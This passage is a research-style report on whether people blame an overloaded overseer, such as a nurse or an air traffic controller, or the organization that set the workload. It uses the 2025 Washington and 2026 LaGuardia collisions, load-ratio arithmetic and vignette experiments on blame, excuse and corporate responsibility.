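# When an overloaded overseer fails: do people blame the person or the organization that set the workload?

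## Overload, blame and the two ways blame can move

Many jobs consist of watching for harm that other people or machines might cause. Nurses watch patients for signs of decline, air traffic controllers watch aircraft for conflicts, and reviewers check what AI systems write or do. In this report, an overseer is anyone in such a job. Overseers rarely decide how much they have to watch. Their employer or institution ("the organization") sets the workload, the staffing and the tools. If it assigns more than anyone could watch, some things go unwatched, and occasionally one ends in injury or death. Relatives, colleagues, journalists and courts then judge who is to blame.

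On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, and all 67 people aboard died. One controller in the tower was working two positions, local control and helicopter control. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the minutes before the collision in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The controller recalled feeling "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling ten aircraft. One helicopter then left, and he decided against asking for a colleague to take the helicopter position. Traffic later rose to twelve aircraft. In the final two minutes he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds. He had told the helicopter crew about the jet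 and meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter, but other aircraft kept calling and he never did. When an automatic conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. He did not give either crew the standard safety alert, which states where the other aircraft is and tells the pilot what to do.

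The NTSB concluded that combining the positions had raised the controller's workload and harmed his performance, and that the tower should have separated them. It also concluded that a standard safety alert could have allowed either crew to avert the collision. A reader of both findings can blame the controller for not giving the alert, the organization for having him do two jobs, or both. Whom do people blame, and which facts about the workload change their minds?

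A single case cannot settle that, and in this one nobody showed that the controller's heavy load was impossible to manage. The tower had enough staff that night, and the supervisor could have split the positions. Some controllers told investigators that combining the positions reduced the work because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

### What blame requires

Blame is a judgment about an agent. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish it from anger, which people can feel at bad weather, and from the judgment that an act was wrong. Someone who blames another person also owes an explanation of what that person did, knew or could have done, whereas people can call an act wrong without saying why.

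An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if something the agent did or failed to do helped bring it about, but this alone does not put the agent at fault. An obligation is a duty to prevent the outcome, and it usually comes with a role. Capacity is the ability to prevent it, which for Malle and colleagues includes both the cognitive ability to foresee the event and the physical ability to stop it. People often mix these ideas together in everyday speech. A nurse "has responsibility" for eight patients, which is an obligation, and "is responsible" for a missed dose, which may mean that she caused it or that she deserves blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* similarly distinguishes having a responsibility from being accountable for something. Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of their model because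 they find it too ambiguous.

In that model, an observer first notices that something bad has happened, then asks whether an agent (a person or a group) caused it. If so, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer weighs the agent's reasons. If not, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity), and blames the agent only if both answers are yes.

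Most misses under overload are unintentional, but some are choices. If a nurse skips a routine check to stay with a patient who cannot breathe, observers who see that as a choice will judge her reasons. When a miss is unintentional, obligation is easier to establish than capacity. A job title is often enough to show obligation, whereas capacity depends on the person's knowledge, skills, tools and opportunities. This works against overseers. Few of the people who know that an air traffic controller must keep aircraft apart will know how many he had on his frequency.

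Capacity matters even when someone had a plain duty and failed in it. One reason is fairness, since a duty to prevent harm requires only what a person can do. Another is that blame, as Malle and colleagues see it, is a means of regulating behaviour and works best on conduct the agent controls. Criticising a nurse who could have prevented the harm may lead her to act differently next time, but if she could not have prevented it, the criticism changes nothing about the next shift, and the person who could have changed the shift hears none of it.

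The evidence is mixed on whether observers actually reason this way. In experiments that Malle and colleagues describe, participants who read about unintentional harm often asked whether someone could have prevented it, though they also asked about background details and other people's part in it. But *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009) found that among ratings of causal impact, controllability and foreseeability, only causal impact predicted blame. If that held generally, a workload that took away an overseer's control would do little to reduce her blame as long as she still looked like the cause. Both findings apply to overload only by analogy, since the first shows what information people want and the second comes from one case of negligence.

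### Each was possible, all were not

The load ratio makes "too much work" precise. It is the time that the assigned cases need, divided by the time available. Take an invented nurse with eight patients, each of whom needs 75 minutes of care during a 480-minute shift:

load ratio = (8 × 75) / 480 = 600 / 480 = 1.25

Above 1, some of the work must go undone. Here the shortfall is 120 minutes, a fifth of all the care the patients need, however the nurse arranges her shift. In practice it would be larger, since the example leaves out breaks and time spent walking between rooms. She could see all eight patients by giving each one 60 minutes, but if proper care takes 75, each would still get 15 minutes too little. A workload is structurally impossible when no one could complete it in the time given, even though any competent person could handle each case in it.

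A load ratio can also be below 1 for a whole evening but far above 1 for a few minutes of it. The Washington controller's final two minutes may have been like that, but nobody can compute his ratio from a count of transmissions, because the count does not show how much time each aircraft needed. Time is also only part of the problem. In its analysis, the NTSB treats workload as something that wears down attention, and cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events.

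Now suppose the nurse misses a ten-minute check and the patient in the sixth bed deteriorates. A relative says she could have done that check. The relative is right, because ten minutes fit easily into a 480-minute shift. The same is true of every other task on her list, taken on its own, but she could not have done them all. If she had gone to the sixth bed, another patient would have lost ten minutes of care.

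Observers, however, see only the sixth bed, a single omission with an obvious remedy, which makes her harder to excuse. Nobody asks about the other tasks she neglected, because they led to no harm, or notices the ones she completed, because they went well. Malle and colleagues report a study in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to a precaution, seat belts, that would have helped. The study did not involve workload, so it is only an analogy, but an overseer's missed check is also a precaution that is brief, familiar and, taken alone, easy.

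Although the nurse could not avoid leaving out 120 minutes of care, she had some control over which care she left out. If the patient in the sixth bed was visibly getting worse while she restocked a cupboard, an observer can accept that the load was impossible and still fault her order of work. The NTSB made a similar criticism in the Washington case. An assistant controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing in the last two minutes, and investigators concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft in the air, since the notes could have waited. This kind of criticism depends on a worker being able to tell which task matters more. If every task looks alike and nothing identifies the dangerous case in advance, the worker has no way to choose a better order and can't be faulted for missing it.

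### Excuse and transfer

Suppose that an observer learns about the overload and blames the nurse less. Has the blame moved to the hospital? It may have, or it may simply have shrunk. An excuse is a fall in the blame placed on the individual. A transfer is a fall in the individual's blame together with a rise in the organization's. Four outcomes are possible when observers learn that the workload was excessive:

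| Blame on the individual | Blame on the organization | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Transfer |
| Falls | Stays the same | Excuse without transfer |
| Stays the same | Rises | More blame in total, and no excuse |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No effect |

Researchers cannot tell these rows apart if they measure blame for only one party. For example, participants might rate the nurse's blame from 0 to 100 and give her an average of 70 when she has five patients (a load ratio of 0.78) and 50 when she has eight. This 20-point drop is an excuse, but it fits the first and second rows equally well because participants did not rate the hospital. If they rated only the hospital and its blame rose, the first and third rows would both remain possible.

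If participants divide 100 points of blame between the nurse and the hospital, every point taken from the nurse must go to the hospital, so any excuse for the nurse will look like a transfer. There is also no good reason to think that the total amount of blame is fixed. Mandel found asymmetric discounting between the actors in his negligence case, which is hard to reconcile with one party's blame rising by as much as the other's falls. To show a transfer, a study has to vary the workload and have participants rate each party separately.

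The two steps also rest on different facts. To excuse the nurse, an observer needs to know that she could not have done everything. To blame the hospital, the observer has to ask the same questions about it: did it cause the overload, did it have a duty to avoid it, and could it have done so? A nurse with eight patients has the same load ratio and the same excuse whether management cut a post or a snowstorm kept two colleagues at home, but the case against the hospital is much stronger if management cut the post.

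A collision at LaGuardia Airport in New York shows how hard it can be to say who set a load. On March 22, 2026, a controller cleared a fire truck to cross a runway 12 seconds before a jet touched down on it, according to AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026). Both pilots died. Homendy warned reporters against "pointing fingers at controllers" in what she called a heavy workload environment, which is a plea for an excuse. The charge is less clear, since early accounts offered several candidates:

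- Weather delays had pushed traffic to 70 flights between 10 p.m. and the crash, against an average of 53, according to Newsmax's *Report Flags Staffing Issue in Deadly LaGuardia Collision* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.
- The same report cited tower rules against combining the local and ground positions before midnight; the crash happened at about 11:37 p.m., and several controllers believed that one person was covering both.
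- Two controllers had left work early that night, an unnamed source told CBS News, in *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*.

An observer could excuse the controller on any of these accounts, but only some give a reason to blame the organization. The one about colleagues who went home may lead the observer to blame other individuals.

### The person approach and the system approach

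Safety researchers describe this choice mostly in terms that come from the psychologist James Reason. *It is time to talk about people* (Searl, Borgi and Chemali, 2010) summarizes his person approach as blaming the individual closest to the error, and his system approach as looking at all the factors that contributed to it. Reason (2000) objected that the person approach isolates unsafe acts from their system context. For example, investigators who look only at the nurse who missed a check will not examine the staffing plan that made it inevitable that some check would be missed.

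Reason also distinguished active failures from latent conditions, which some writers call latent errors or latent failures. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery. Latent conditions are weaknesses that lie dormant in the organization until they combine with an active failure. *Patient safety and patient assessment in pre-hospital care*, a study protocol that uses his framework, counts a lack of resources and poor working schedules among them. In the nursing example, the missed check is the active failure and the load ratio of 1.25 is the latent condition. Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes in the slices line up.

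Explaining an accident in these terms does not by itself assign blame. The system approach starts from the premise that people make mistakes even in the best organizations, and a reader can take that as a reason to blame no one, which is excuse without transfer. But latent conditions come from decisions, such as approving the schedule, and an observer who traces the accident back to such a decision may blame the person who made it or the institution behind them. Reason himself thought some actions deserve blame, and he wanted organizations to have a "just culture", a shared understanding of which ones do.

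The Washington investigation applied the system approach to an overseer's miss. The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control and had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach. It then lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, followed by the tower team's degraded performance, which the NTSB attributes to the high workload of the combined positions and the lack of any process for assessing risk as it arose. The missing safety alerts come last, as the result of that chain.

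Accident investigators have a year and a staff to trace such a chain, and they are trained to look for one. Other observers may stop much earlier. Wangler, Fujikawa and colleagues (2011), in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, repeat Reason's remark that blaming individuals is easier and more satisfying than targeting institutions. They offer no experiment to support this, but it fits with correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and give too little weight to the situation.

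## Does overload lower the blame placed on the individual?

A limited search found no experiment that varied workload, staffing or fatigue and had participants rate both the person who erred and the employer. The closest studies vary similar conditions, such as distraction, hurry or coercion. Most of them measure only blame for the individual, so they can show whether that blame falls but not whether it shifts to the employer.

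### A full mind and a hurried one

The closest tests are two vignette experiments in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, in which participants read versions of a short story that differ in one or more details and then make judgments about it. A man starts a new job, and someone warns him that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. He turns it that way anyway, and a co-worker is stuck in the office all day until a handyman arrives. In one version, the man is thinking hard about a meeting with his boss as he reaches for the knob. In the other, nothing distracts him. On a scale from 0 to 100, 41 participants rated his blame at an average of 48.66 when his mind was clear and 38.90 when he was preoccupied, so preoccupation lowered blame by about a fifth.

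In some versions of the story, the man's door knobs at home turned counter-clockwise, which would have given him the wrong habit. Having the habit also lowered his blame by about ten points. But preoccupation lowered his blame as much without the habit as with it, so participants seem to have accepted preoccupation as an excuse by itself.

Whether the man was in a hurry had no detectable effect on blame. Another 40 participants read either that he was late for a meeting and rushing to fetch his laptop, or that he was early and hesitated before turning the knob. The researchers suggest that participants attributed even the hesitant turn to habit because they already knew he had turned the knob the wrong way. Participants may also have held his lateness against him, but the experiment did not test this.

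Both results apply to overload only by analogy. Nobody had given this man more tasks than he could finish, and he had only one door knob to remember. Each participant also read both versions of the story, which makes the difference hard to miss, whereas someone who reads about a real accident sees only one version.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* avoids that last problem, because each of its 198 participants saw only one level of difficulty. They read six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash, set in either simple or complex traffic, and those who read about complex traffic blamed the driver less. This comparison pools human and automated drivers. A driver with too much happening around him is still only an analogy, but he is closer to the Washington controller in his last two minutes than a man at a door is.

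### Stress excuses in part

Stress leaves people with less attention for the task at hand. *Responsibility for forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) tested whether observers make allowance for this. In the first two studies, a character named Randy takes a phone call, then forgets to buy ingredients for a birthday cake as he had promised and drives past the shop. In the third, he forgets to submit a travel form at work after a call. The studies varied how stressful the call was and how much Randy cared about the task.

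| Participants | High-stress call | Low-stress call | Effect of stress on blame (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 281 | He will probably miss a promotion he needed to help pay his mortgage | He will probably get the promotion | .048 |
| 399 | He is losing his job | He will probably miss a promotion that would have paid for a vacation | .152 |
| 387 | His father is in hospital with chest pain | His brother can't come to a football game | .360 |

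Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after setting aside the variation that other factors explain. In the third study, stress explained over a third of the remaining variation in blame, which is a large effect for a vignette experiment. How much Randy cared never explained more than 3.4%.

Murray and colleagues suspect that the first effect was small because some participants thought Randy had brought the stress on himself by taking a mortgage he could not afford without a promotion. If so, people excuse stress only when the person under it did not cause it, and they would be more likely to excuse an overseer whose employer set her workload. But the size of the effect does not establish this, because the stories also changed in other ways. A father's chest pain and a spare football ticket differ much more than the two promotions do.

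Even at high stress, participants held Randy somewhat responsible. Murray and colleagues call this a partial excuse. That response is sensible, since the call made it harder, but not impossible, for Randy to remember to stop at the shop. For that reason too, these studies are only analogies for an overloaded overseer, and also because the stress came from bad news rather than a workload set by an employer.

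An overseer also cannot count on being excused because her failure was a lapse. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven experiments with 6,181 participants, in which people who explained a failure by saying they had forgotten usually received more blame than they otherwise would have. Participants tended to think that the person could and should have prevented the lapse. Forgetting lowered blame only when it seemed hard to prevent, because the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment. The experiments did not test workload, but they suggest that saying "I forgot to check him" would increase the blame on an overloaded nurse. She would do better to explain how she was trying to keep track of eight patients and why it could not have worked.

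### Blame that survives coercion

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested how observers judge someone who they can plainly see had no choice. In their story, a man, Bill, has a wife who is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank, and he does.

The first experiment, with 72 students, varied how tightly the hijackers controlled Bill. Under moderate constraint, there were three nervous hijackers, armed troops were outside, and Bill could have stalled. Under high constraint, he faced four machine guns and a threat to kill him, Frank and ten other passengers. A second experiment, with 48 students, added a drug that left him unable to disobey. The stories also varied whether Bill wanted Frank dead.

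When Bill shot reluctantly, students rated his responsibility at 4.38 out of 7 under moderate constraint, 3.11 under high constraint and 2.25 under the drug. A separate group, who read that he had hunted Frank down of his own accord, gave him 6.44. Students therefore held Bill less responsible as the constraint increased, and in the second experiment they also held the hijackers more responsible. But even the drugged Bill, who felt like a puppet, was rated above 1, the bottom of the scale. Woolfolk and colleagues think that some students were unwilling to use the lowest ratings. The groups were also small, with about eight students for each version in the second experiment.

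Wanting to kill Frank clearly raised Bill's responsibility under the drug, to 3.25, even though he could not have done otherwise. Whether Randy cared hardly mattered, probably because he was at worst indifferent to a cake, whereas Bill wanted the harm itself. By analogy, overload might still excuse a nurse who missed a check she found tedious, but excuse her much less if she disliked the patient.

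Coercion is also a poor match for overload because a gun is much easier to see than a staffing schedule, and its effect on what a person can do is obvious. Yet even with four machine guns pointed at Bill, a further 48 students rated his freedom to act otherwise at 3.08 out of 7.

### Why observers overlook the load

Correspondence bias is the first obstacle to overload lowering blame. Under the discounting principle, observers should infer little about a person's character from an act that the situation forced. But in a long series of experiments that Woolfolk and colleagues review, participants inferred attitudes and traits from behaviour even when the person obviously had no choice. Later studies found this bias less pervasive than early demonstrations had suggested, and some psychologists object that ordinary people don't sort causes neatly into "person" and "situation". Woolfolk and colleagues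 still conclude that observers regularly give the person more weight than the discounting principle allows.

Two studies of car accidents looked for the bias in judgments of blame. *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021) reports the first, in which 360 participants imagined an accident in favourable or unfavourable circumstances, with themselves or a stranger driving. Participants adjusted how much they blamed the situation to fit the circumstances only when they imagined themselves driving. The circumstances made no significant difference to how much they blamed the driver's character, but some people have a general tendency to neglect situations, and this helped to explain those ratings. In the second study, a mock civil trial with 212 participants, the same tendency mattered for judgments of both blame and negligence. Neither study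 varied workload, but the trial suggests by analogy that two jurors could hear the same evidence about a nurse's eight patients and differ over how much it excuses her.

A proposal by Murray and Krasich (2022) may explain why people allow for circumstances only when they picture themselves in them. They propose that observers blame negligent people according to how much control those people seem to have over their thoughts and attention, and that observers estimate this from their own sense of control. Someone reading about a missed check usually has little else to think about, so if the proposal is right, that reader will overestimate how well a nurse can direct her attention in the eleventh hour of a shift.

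People who work in the same conditions are not necessarily more sympathetic to a colleague who makes an error. *Patient safety culture as perceived by operating room professionals* reports interviews with operating-room staff, all of whom said they had too few colleagues to keep patients safe. One surgeon said people there generally treated errors as "a lack of skills and recklessness" and rarely as something the team shared. The interviews describe one workplace from its staff's perspective and did not measure blame.

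Even an observer who has no view of the nurse's character may still focus on her when imagining how the accident could have gone differently. The observer can imagine the patient living by changing one small thing, that she did the check, whereas a change in staffing requires imagining another nurse on the ward, a budget that pays for her, and that nurse doing the check. When people in experiments imagined how accidents could have gone differently, they did focus on human actions, and this led them to favour remedies that changed people's behaviour over those that changed the equipment or the organization.

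*With Inadequate Staffing, 'Nonessential' Care Goes First–Then Patient Safety*, a nurse's account on the American Journal of Nursing's blog, AJN Off the Charts, describes a manager reasoning this way. A colleague in intensive care had three patients when she made an error giving a medication that others had already ordered and labelled wrongly. The manager left the workload out of the investigation because "an extra patient shouldn't make any difference" to the procedure for giving medications. That is true of one medication considered alone, as it was of each check on the earlier nurse's list. But the omission meant that anyone who later read the file would not learn about the third patient. This account is a single anecdote.

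People also assign more blame when the outcome is worse. If a driver parks on a slope without setting the handbrake, people judge him more harshly if the car rolls away and hits someone than if it stays put. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested for this outcome bias in hospital incidents, and they cite a meta-analysis from 2000 as part of the evidence that it occurs elsewhere. Their 212 participants read about a fall, an X-ray incident and a wrong dose, along with the contributing factors an investigation had found for each. Versions of each incident differed only in the harm to the patient. On a five-point scale, ratings of staff responsibility averaged 2.99 when there was little or no harm, 3.16 after severe harm and 3.25 after a death. Between the mildest outcome and the worst, the share of participants who chose at least one punitive recommendation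 rose from 25% to 34% among the public and from 12.7% to 25.4% among healthcare staff.

A quarter of a point is a small effect on a five-point scale, and ratings depended more on who was judging. Members of the public rated staff responsibility at 3.67 on average, while clinicians with expertise in patient safety rated it at 2.82, a gap more than three times as large. Experts may know more about what staff can manage, or their training may have taught them to look for causes in the system. Lea and colleagues also asked how avoidable the incidents were, and participants rated them at about 4 out of 5 whatever happened to the patient. Participants could thus easily imagine a better outcome even after reading what had contributed to the incident.

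The study did not vary workload, but outcome bias matters for overload because observers usually look only at the omission that did harm. An overloaded overseer therefore seldom gets the milder judgment that people give to harmless omissions.

### When blaming the overseer is fair

Not all of this blame is a mistake, since an overloaded overseer still chooses what to check first and how to use her time. How far the load excuses her depends on how much any overseer could have done. If every case takes the same time, an overseer can check at most 1 divided by the load ratio of them, which is 80% at a load ratio of 1.25. If one case is dangerous but looks like the others, an overseer who works perfectly will still miss it 20% of the time. One who wastes time and checks only 60% of the cases will miss it 40% of the time. The load accounts for half of that risk, so an observer could reasonably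 treat it as half an excuse. At a load ratio of 4, even perfect work would miss the dangerous case 75% of the time, so the load would almost completely excuse an overseer who checked 20% of the cases and missed it 80% of the time.

Observers can also consider what the person did before the lapse. *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018) discusses the philosophical "tracing" account, on which a person may deserve blame for a lapse she could not control at the time if it resulted from something she did intentionally beforehand. The Washington controller could not have brought in a second person in his final two minutes, but some minutes earlier he had decided not to ask for one. An observer who blames him for that decision should judge it by the traffic he had then, when a helicopter had just left, not by the twelve aircraft he had later.

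This defence applies to Randy, who could have remembered, and it may apply to the man at the door, who had been warned. It does not justify the harsher ratings that Lea and colleagues found after a death, because the staff had done exactly the same things in every version. It also cannot justify the responsibility that students assigned to a drugged man, if they meant those ratings literally.

An experiment would have to vary both the load ratio and whether the dangerous case stood out to show whether observers judge an overloaded person fairly or carelessly. If nothing distinguished the patient a nurse missed, fair observers would blame her less at a load ratio of 1.25 than at 0.78. If an alarm was sounding, they would make much less allowance for the load. Observers who ignored the load would blame her equally at both ratios. The existing studies make it likely that people who understood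 what was competing for her attention would partly excuse her, but they give no sound basis for estimating how much.

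## When people blame the organization

People who excuse a nurse with eight patients will also blame the hospital only if they think the hospital can act and has duties of its own. They must also think it controlled the staffing and knew, or should have known, that one nurse could not cope.

Psychologists have mostly studied judgments like these using stories about companies that injure, poison or overcharge people. None of the experiments below varied an overseer's workload, so they apply to overload only by analogy.

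### An agent without feelings

Most people readily see a company as an agent. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) reports four experiments in which participants thought that companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. Participants got angry at companies that did wrong but felt little sympathy for companies that were wronged. The gap in sympathy disappeared among senior executives, and it also disappeared when the researchers presented Google in human terms. Participants saw a sports team as very capable of feeling but weak as an agent, and they felt more sympathy and less anger toward it than toward companies.

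This should help an overloaded nurse. Observers can imagine her exhaustion, but they may make little allowance for a hospital that tried and failed to recruit. It is uncertain how far this applies to hospitals, however, because people may see a hospital less as a company and more as the group of people who work there.

### The same act by a person and by a company

Hans and Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, tested whether people judge an organization differently from a person for the same act. They gave 201 students a story in which either "Mr. Jones" or "the Jones Corporation" hired five workers to clear debris from a lot. After two weeks, four of the workers complained of dizziness, and Jones told them to carry on and report back if they felt worse. Three later went to hospital with severe breathing problems, and all five had some permanent lung damage.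 Inspectors found a highly toxic substance in the debris. The students then judged a civil claim for $440,000 and a criminal charge.

| Average judgment | Mr. Jones | Jones Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Total award to the workers | $151,584 | $247,610 |
| Part of the award for pain and suffering | $82,178 | $170,700 |
| Guilt of criminal negligence (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 3.51 |
| Recklessness | 2.50 | 3.08 |
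| Knew beforehand that workers might come to harm | 1.52 | 1.89 |
| Harm done to the workers | 3.87 | 3.78 |

Students awarded more against the corporation, but apparently not just because it could afford to pay. They did think it was more likely to have insurance and less likely to go bankrupt, but how rich they thought Jones was did not predict the size of the award. About a quarter of the variation in awards was explained by how reckless they thought Jones had been. Hans and Ermann infer that students held the corporation to a higher standard of care.

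They offer two explanations for this. Students may have expected an organization, with its many people and specialized skills, to foresee more than one man could, or they may have distrusted corporations. The evidence on distrust is mixed. Students' opinions of the ethics of business executives had no clear relation to their verdicts, but the more liberal students awarded more against the corporation.

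If people expect more foresight from organizations, they may think a hospital should have known that its load ratio was 1.25, even if no manager ever worked it out, because the hospital knows how many patients and nurses it has on each shift. But the Jones story is much simpler than a case of overload, since Jones personally sent dizzy workers back to the lot, whereas a hospital's schedule affects the patient through a nurse's work. Each student also judged only one wrongdoer, so the experiment cannot show whether blaming a corporation reduces the blame on someone who works for it.

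In later experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants thought an organization had done more harm than an individual even when the harm was identical. Jeffrey Pfeffer, one of the researchers, thinks this is because people assume that organizations, which often have more power, also had more choice. Hans and Ermann's students saw no such difference in harm but still judged the corporation more harshly, so exaggerating the harm cannot fully explain the harsher judgments.

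### "The company" or "the people who run it"

A corporation differs from Mr. Jones in its size, money and structure, and any of these could explain the harsher judgment. In *The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members*, Tang, Koval and colleagues removed these differences by describing the same group either as an organization or as its members. In one story, some participants read about Keller's Market, a catering company that three caterers own and run, and others read about Pauline, Trevor and Jan, three caterers who own and run Keller's Market.

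In their second experiment, 214 participants saw the same chart of everyone who worked at a delivery firm, then learned that the firm had charged customers for services they had not ordered. Participants who read about "AllExpress" rated its control over the charges at 5.74 out of 7 and its responsibility at 6.08. Those who read about "Taylor, Amy, and the others" rated their control at 4.30 and their responsibility at 4.59. Both groups thought the firm had about the same resources, so a belief that organizations are richer does not explain this result either.

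The effect was usually smaller than that. In an experiment with 742 participants, the average responsibility rating was 5.86 for the organization and 5.61 for its members. Tang and colleagues doubled the planned sample after their first result for responsibility was not statistically significant, which makes a false positive more likely.

The evidence on punishment is mixed. When food from a faulty cold room made customers ill, 184 students gave the caterer almost the same business grade whether it was described as an organization or as its members. In a follow-up where the caterer had cut costs on the cold room, 407 participants chose harsher penalties for the organization (5.11 out of 7) than for its members (4.72).

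Another experiment suggests why the wording matters. Participants learned that customers had fallen ill because a caterer bought ingredients from an uncertified supplier. Without further information, they held the organization more responsible than its members (5.17 against 4.83). But when the story added that the caterer had complete control over the food's quality and had deliberately skipped a check to save money, the wording made no significant difference (5.21 against 5.31). The report gives 377 participants, but its statistics imply about twice as many. The result still makes sense, because readers who don't know how much control someone had must guess, and they guess higher for an organization than for three named people.

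By analogy, people who read that "the hospital" ran a ward with too few nurses may assume it had a choice, while people who read that "the managers" did so may picture a few people doing their best. The wording should matter less once readers learn who approved the staffing. But the experiments changed only the description of the organization and included no overloaded employee, so they cannot show whether people who judge the hospital more harshly would blame the nurse less.

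People do not always judge organizations more harshly than individuals. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a company less harshly than a person for breaking a contract to take a more lucrative offer, and saw the company's breach as a reasonable business decision. Some observers may see thin staffing the same way.

### Blaming the person in charge

People who blame the hospital may still find it unsatisfying to be angry with it. Shoemaker (2019) describes a tension: corporations seem to deserve blame for the harm they cause, but angry blame does not seem to work on them. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* suggests that this is because people often want a wrongdoer to suffer, and an organization seems unable to.

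Some observers blame a leader in the organization's place. Zemba, Young and Morris (2006), in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, call this proxy blame and expected more of it in Japan than in the United States. To separate it from ordinary blame for bad management, they told some students about a leader who arrived too late to have caused the accident. A school cook forgot to refrigerate some eggs, and a pupil got food poisoning. The principal then retired and a new one took over. About half of the 56 American and 60 Japanese students in the experiment read this version. The students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 4.

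| Average responsibility | American students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| School | 2.94 | 3.84 |
| New principal | 1.29 | 2.16 |

American students almost entirely cleared the new principal. Japanese students held the principal somewhat responsible, although they accepted that the principal could not have prevented the poisoning. The Japanese students' harsher view of the school partly explained this difference. Blame for the school also carried over to the principal more strongly among students who thought the principal represented the school.

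In a further experiment, students considered a case in which two factories had released waste into a lake and the mixture later made residents ill. Japanese students rated the chief executives' responsibility at 8.41 out of 10 if the two firms had merged since the release, and at 6.93 if the firms were still separate. American students did not blame the executives more after a merger. Zemba and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who blamed the organization more also blamed an innocent manager more, but only when it was difficult to punish the organization directly. This fits the idea that observers blame the manager when they have no other way to act on their blame of the organization.

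Proxy blame can make a transfer of blame harder to measure. People might blame a new hospital director for a staffing plan that her predecessor approved, and researchers who asked only about her could mistake this for a judgment that she had done something wrong. Researchers need separate ratings of the nurse, the director and the hospital to tell the two apart.

### Is the total fixed?

The first experiment by Zemba and colleagues provides good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of blame to hand out, so blaming the hospital more doesn't have to mean blaming the nurse less. They sent a questionnaire to residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, and 325 people read about a shipping company employee who was speeding and hit someone. The company strictly forbade speeding. The employee was either driving on the job or using his own car on a holiday to help a friend or his supervisor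 move. Respondents rated each party separately from 1 to 4.

| Average responsibility | On holiday, helping a friend | On the job |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| Company | 1.78 | 3.52 |
| Supervisor at the time | 1.95 | 3.11 |
| New supervisor, who took over afterwards | 1.50 | 2.06 |

The company's responsibility rating nearly doubled, but the driver's stayed the same. His was already so near the top of the scale that it could hardly have risen, but it had plenty of room to fall. In the terms used for the nurse and the hospital, total blame rose and the driver was not excused.

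The result also shows that people can hold an organization responsible simply because someone was working for it at the time. Respondents held the company largely responsible for this reason, even though it had a rule against exactly what the driver did. A nurse's missed check always happens at work, so observers may hold the hospital partly responsible before they hear anything about staffing.

But being on the job didn't make it harder for the driver to slow down, so respondents had a new reason to blame the company but no new reason to excuse him. The experiment therefore shows that total blame can grow, but not whether blame shifts from the individual to the organization when the same fact excuses one and implicates the other, as an impossible workload would.

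The way a study measures blame can hide this difference. Suppose one group of participants reads about a nurse with five patients and another reads about a nurse with eight. Both groups rate how much they blame the nurse and the hospital, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

| | Five patients | Eight patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, separate rating | 60 | 60 | 0 |
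| Hospital, separate rating | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Nurse, share of 100 points | 75 | 50 | −25 |
| Hospital, share of 100 points | 25 | 50 | +25 |

The shares show what would happen if the participants instead had to divide 100 points between the two in the same proportions:

nurse's share = 100 × nurse's rating / (nurse's rating + hospital's rating)

The nurse's share of the blame is 100 × 60 / 80 = 75 with five patients and 100 × 60 / 120 = 50 with eight. Participants rated the nurse's blame at 60 in both cases, even though the nurse's share fell by 25 points and the hospital's rose by the same amount.

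Something similar happened with the school cook. Students rated the main cause of the poisoning on a scale from the cook's carelessness (1) to poor school management (4), so they could attribute more to the school only by attributing less to the cook. American students averaged 1.57 and Japanese students 2.25. When they rated the cook's responsibility separately, both groups put it close to the maximum of 4, so the Japanese students' higher average on the first scale does not necessarily mean they were more lenient towards the cook. Part of the contrast between the two sets of ratings may arise because cause and responsibility are different questions.

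Because some students may rate everyone highly, Zemba and colleagues then adjusted each student's responsibility ratings by comparing them with one another. The American students' average rating for the cook was only slightly higher than the Japanese students' before the adjustment, but significantly higher after it. The concern about how people use scales is reasonable, but the adjustment makes the cook's rating depend on everyone else's, much as dividing 100 points among them does.

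Dividing 100 points is still useful when there is a fixed sum to divide, such as the cost of compensating a patient. Separate ratings need a scale that leaves room for blame to rise as well as fall.

### When one party limits another

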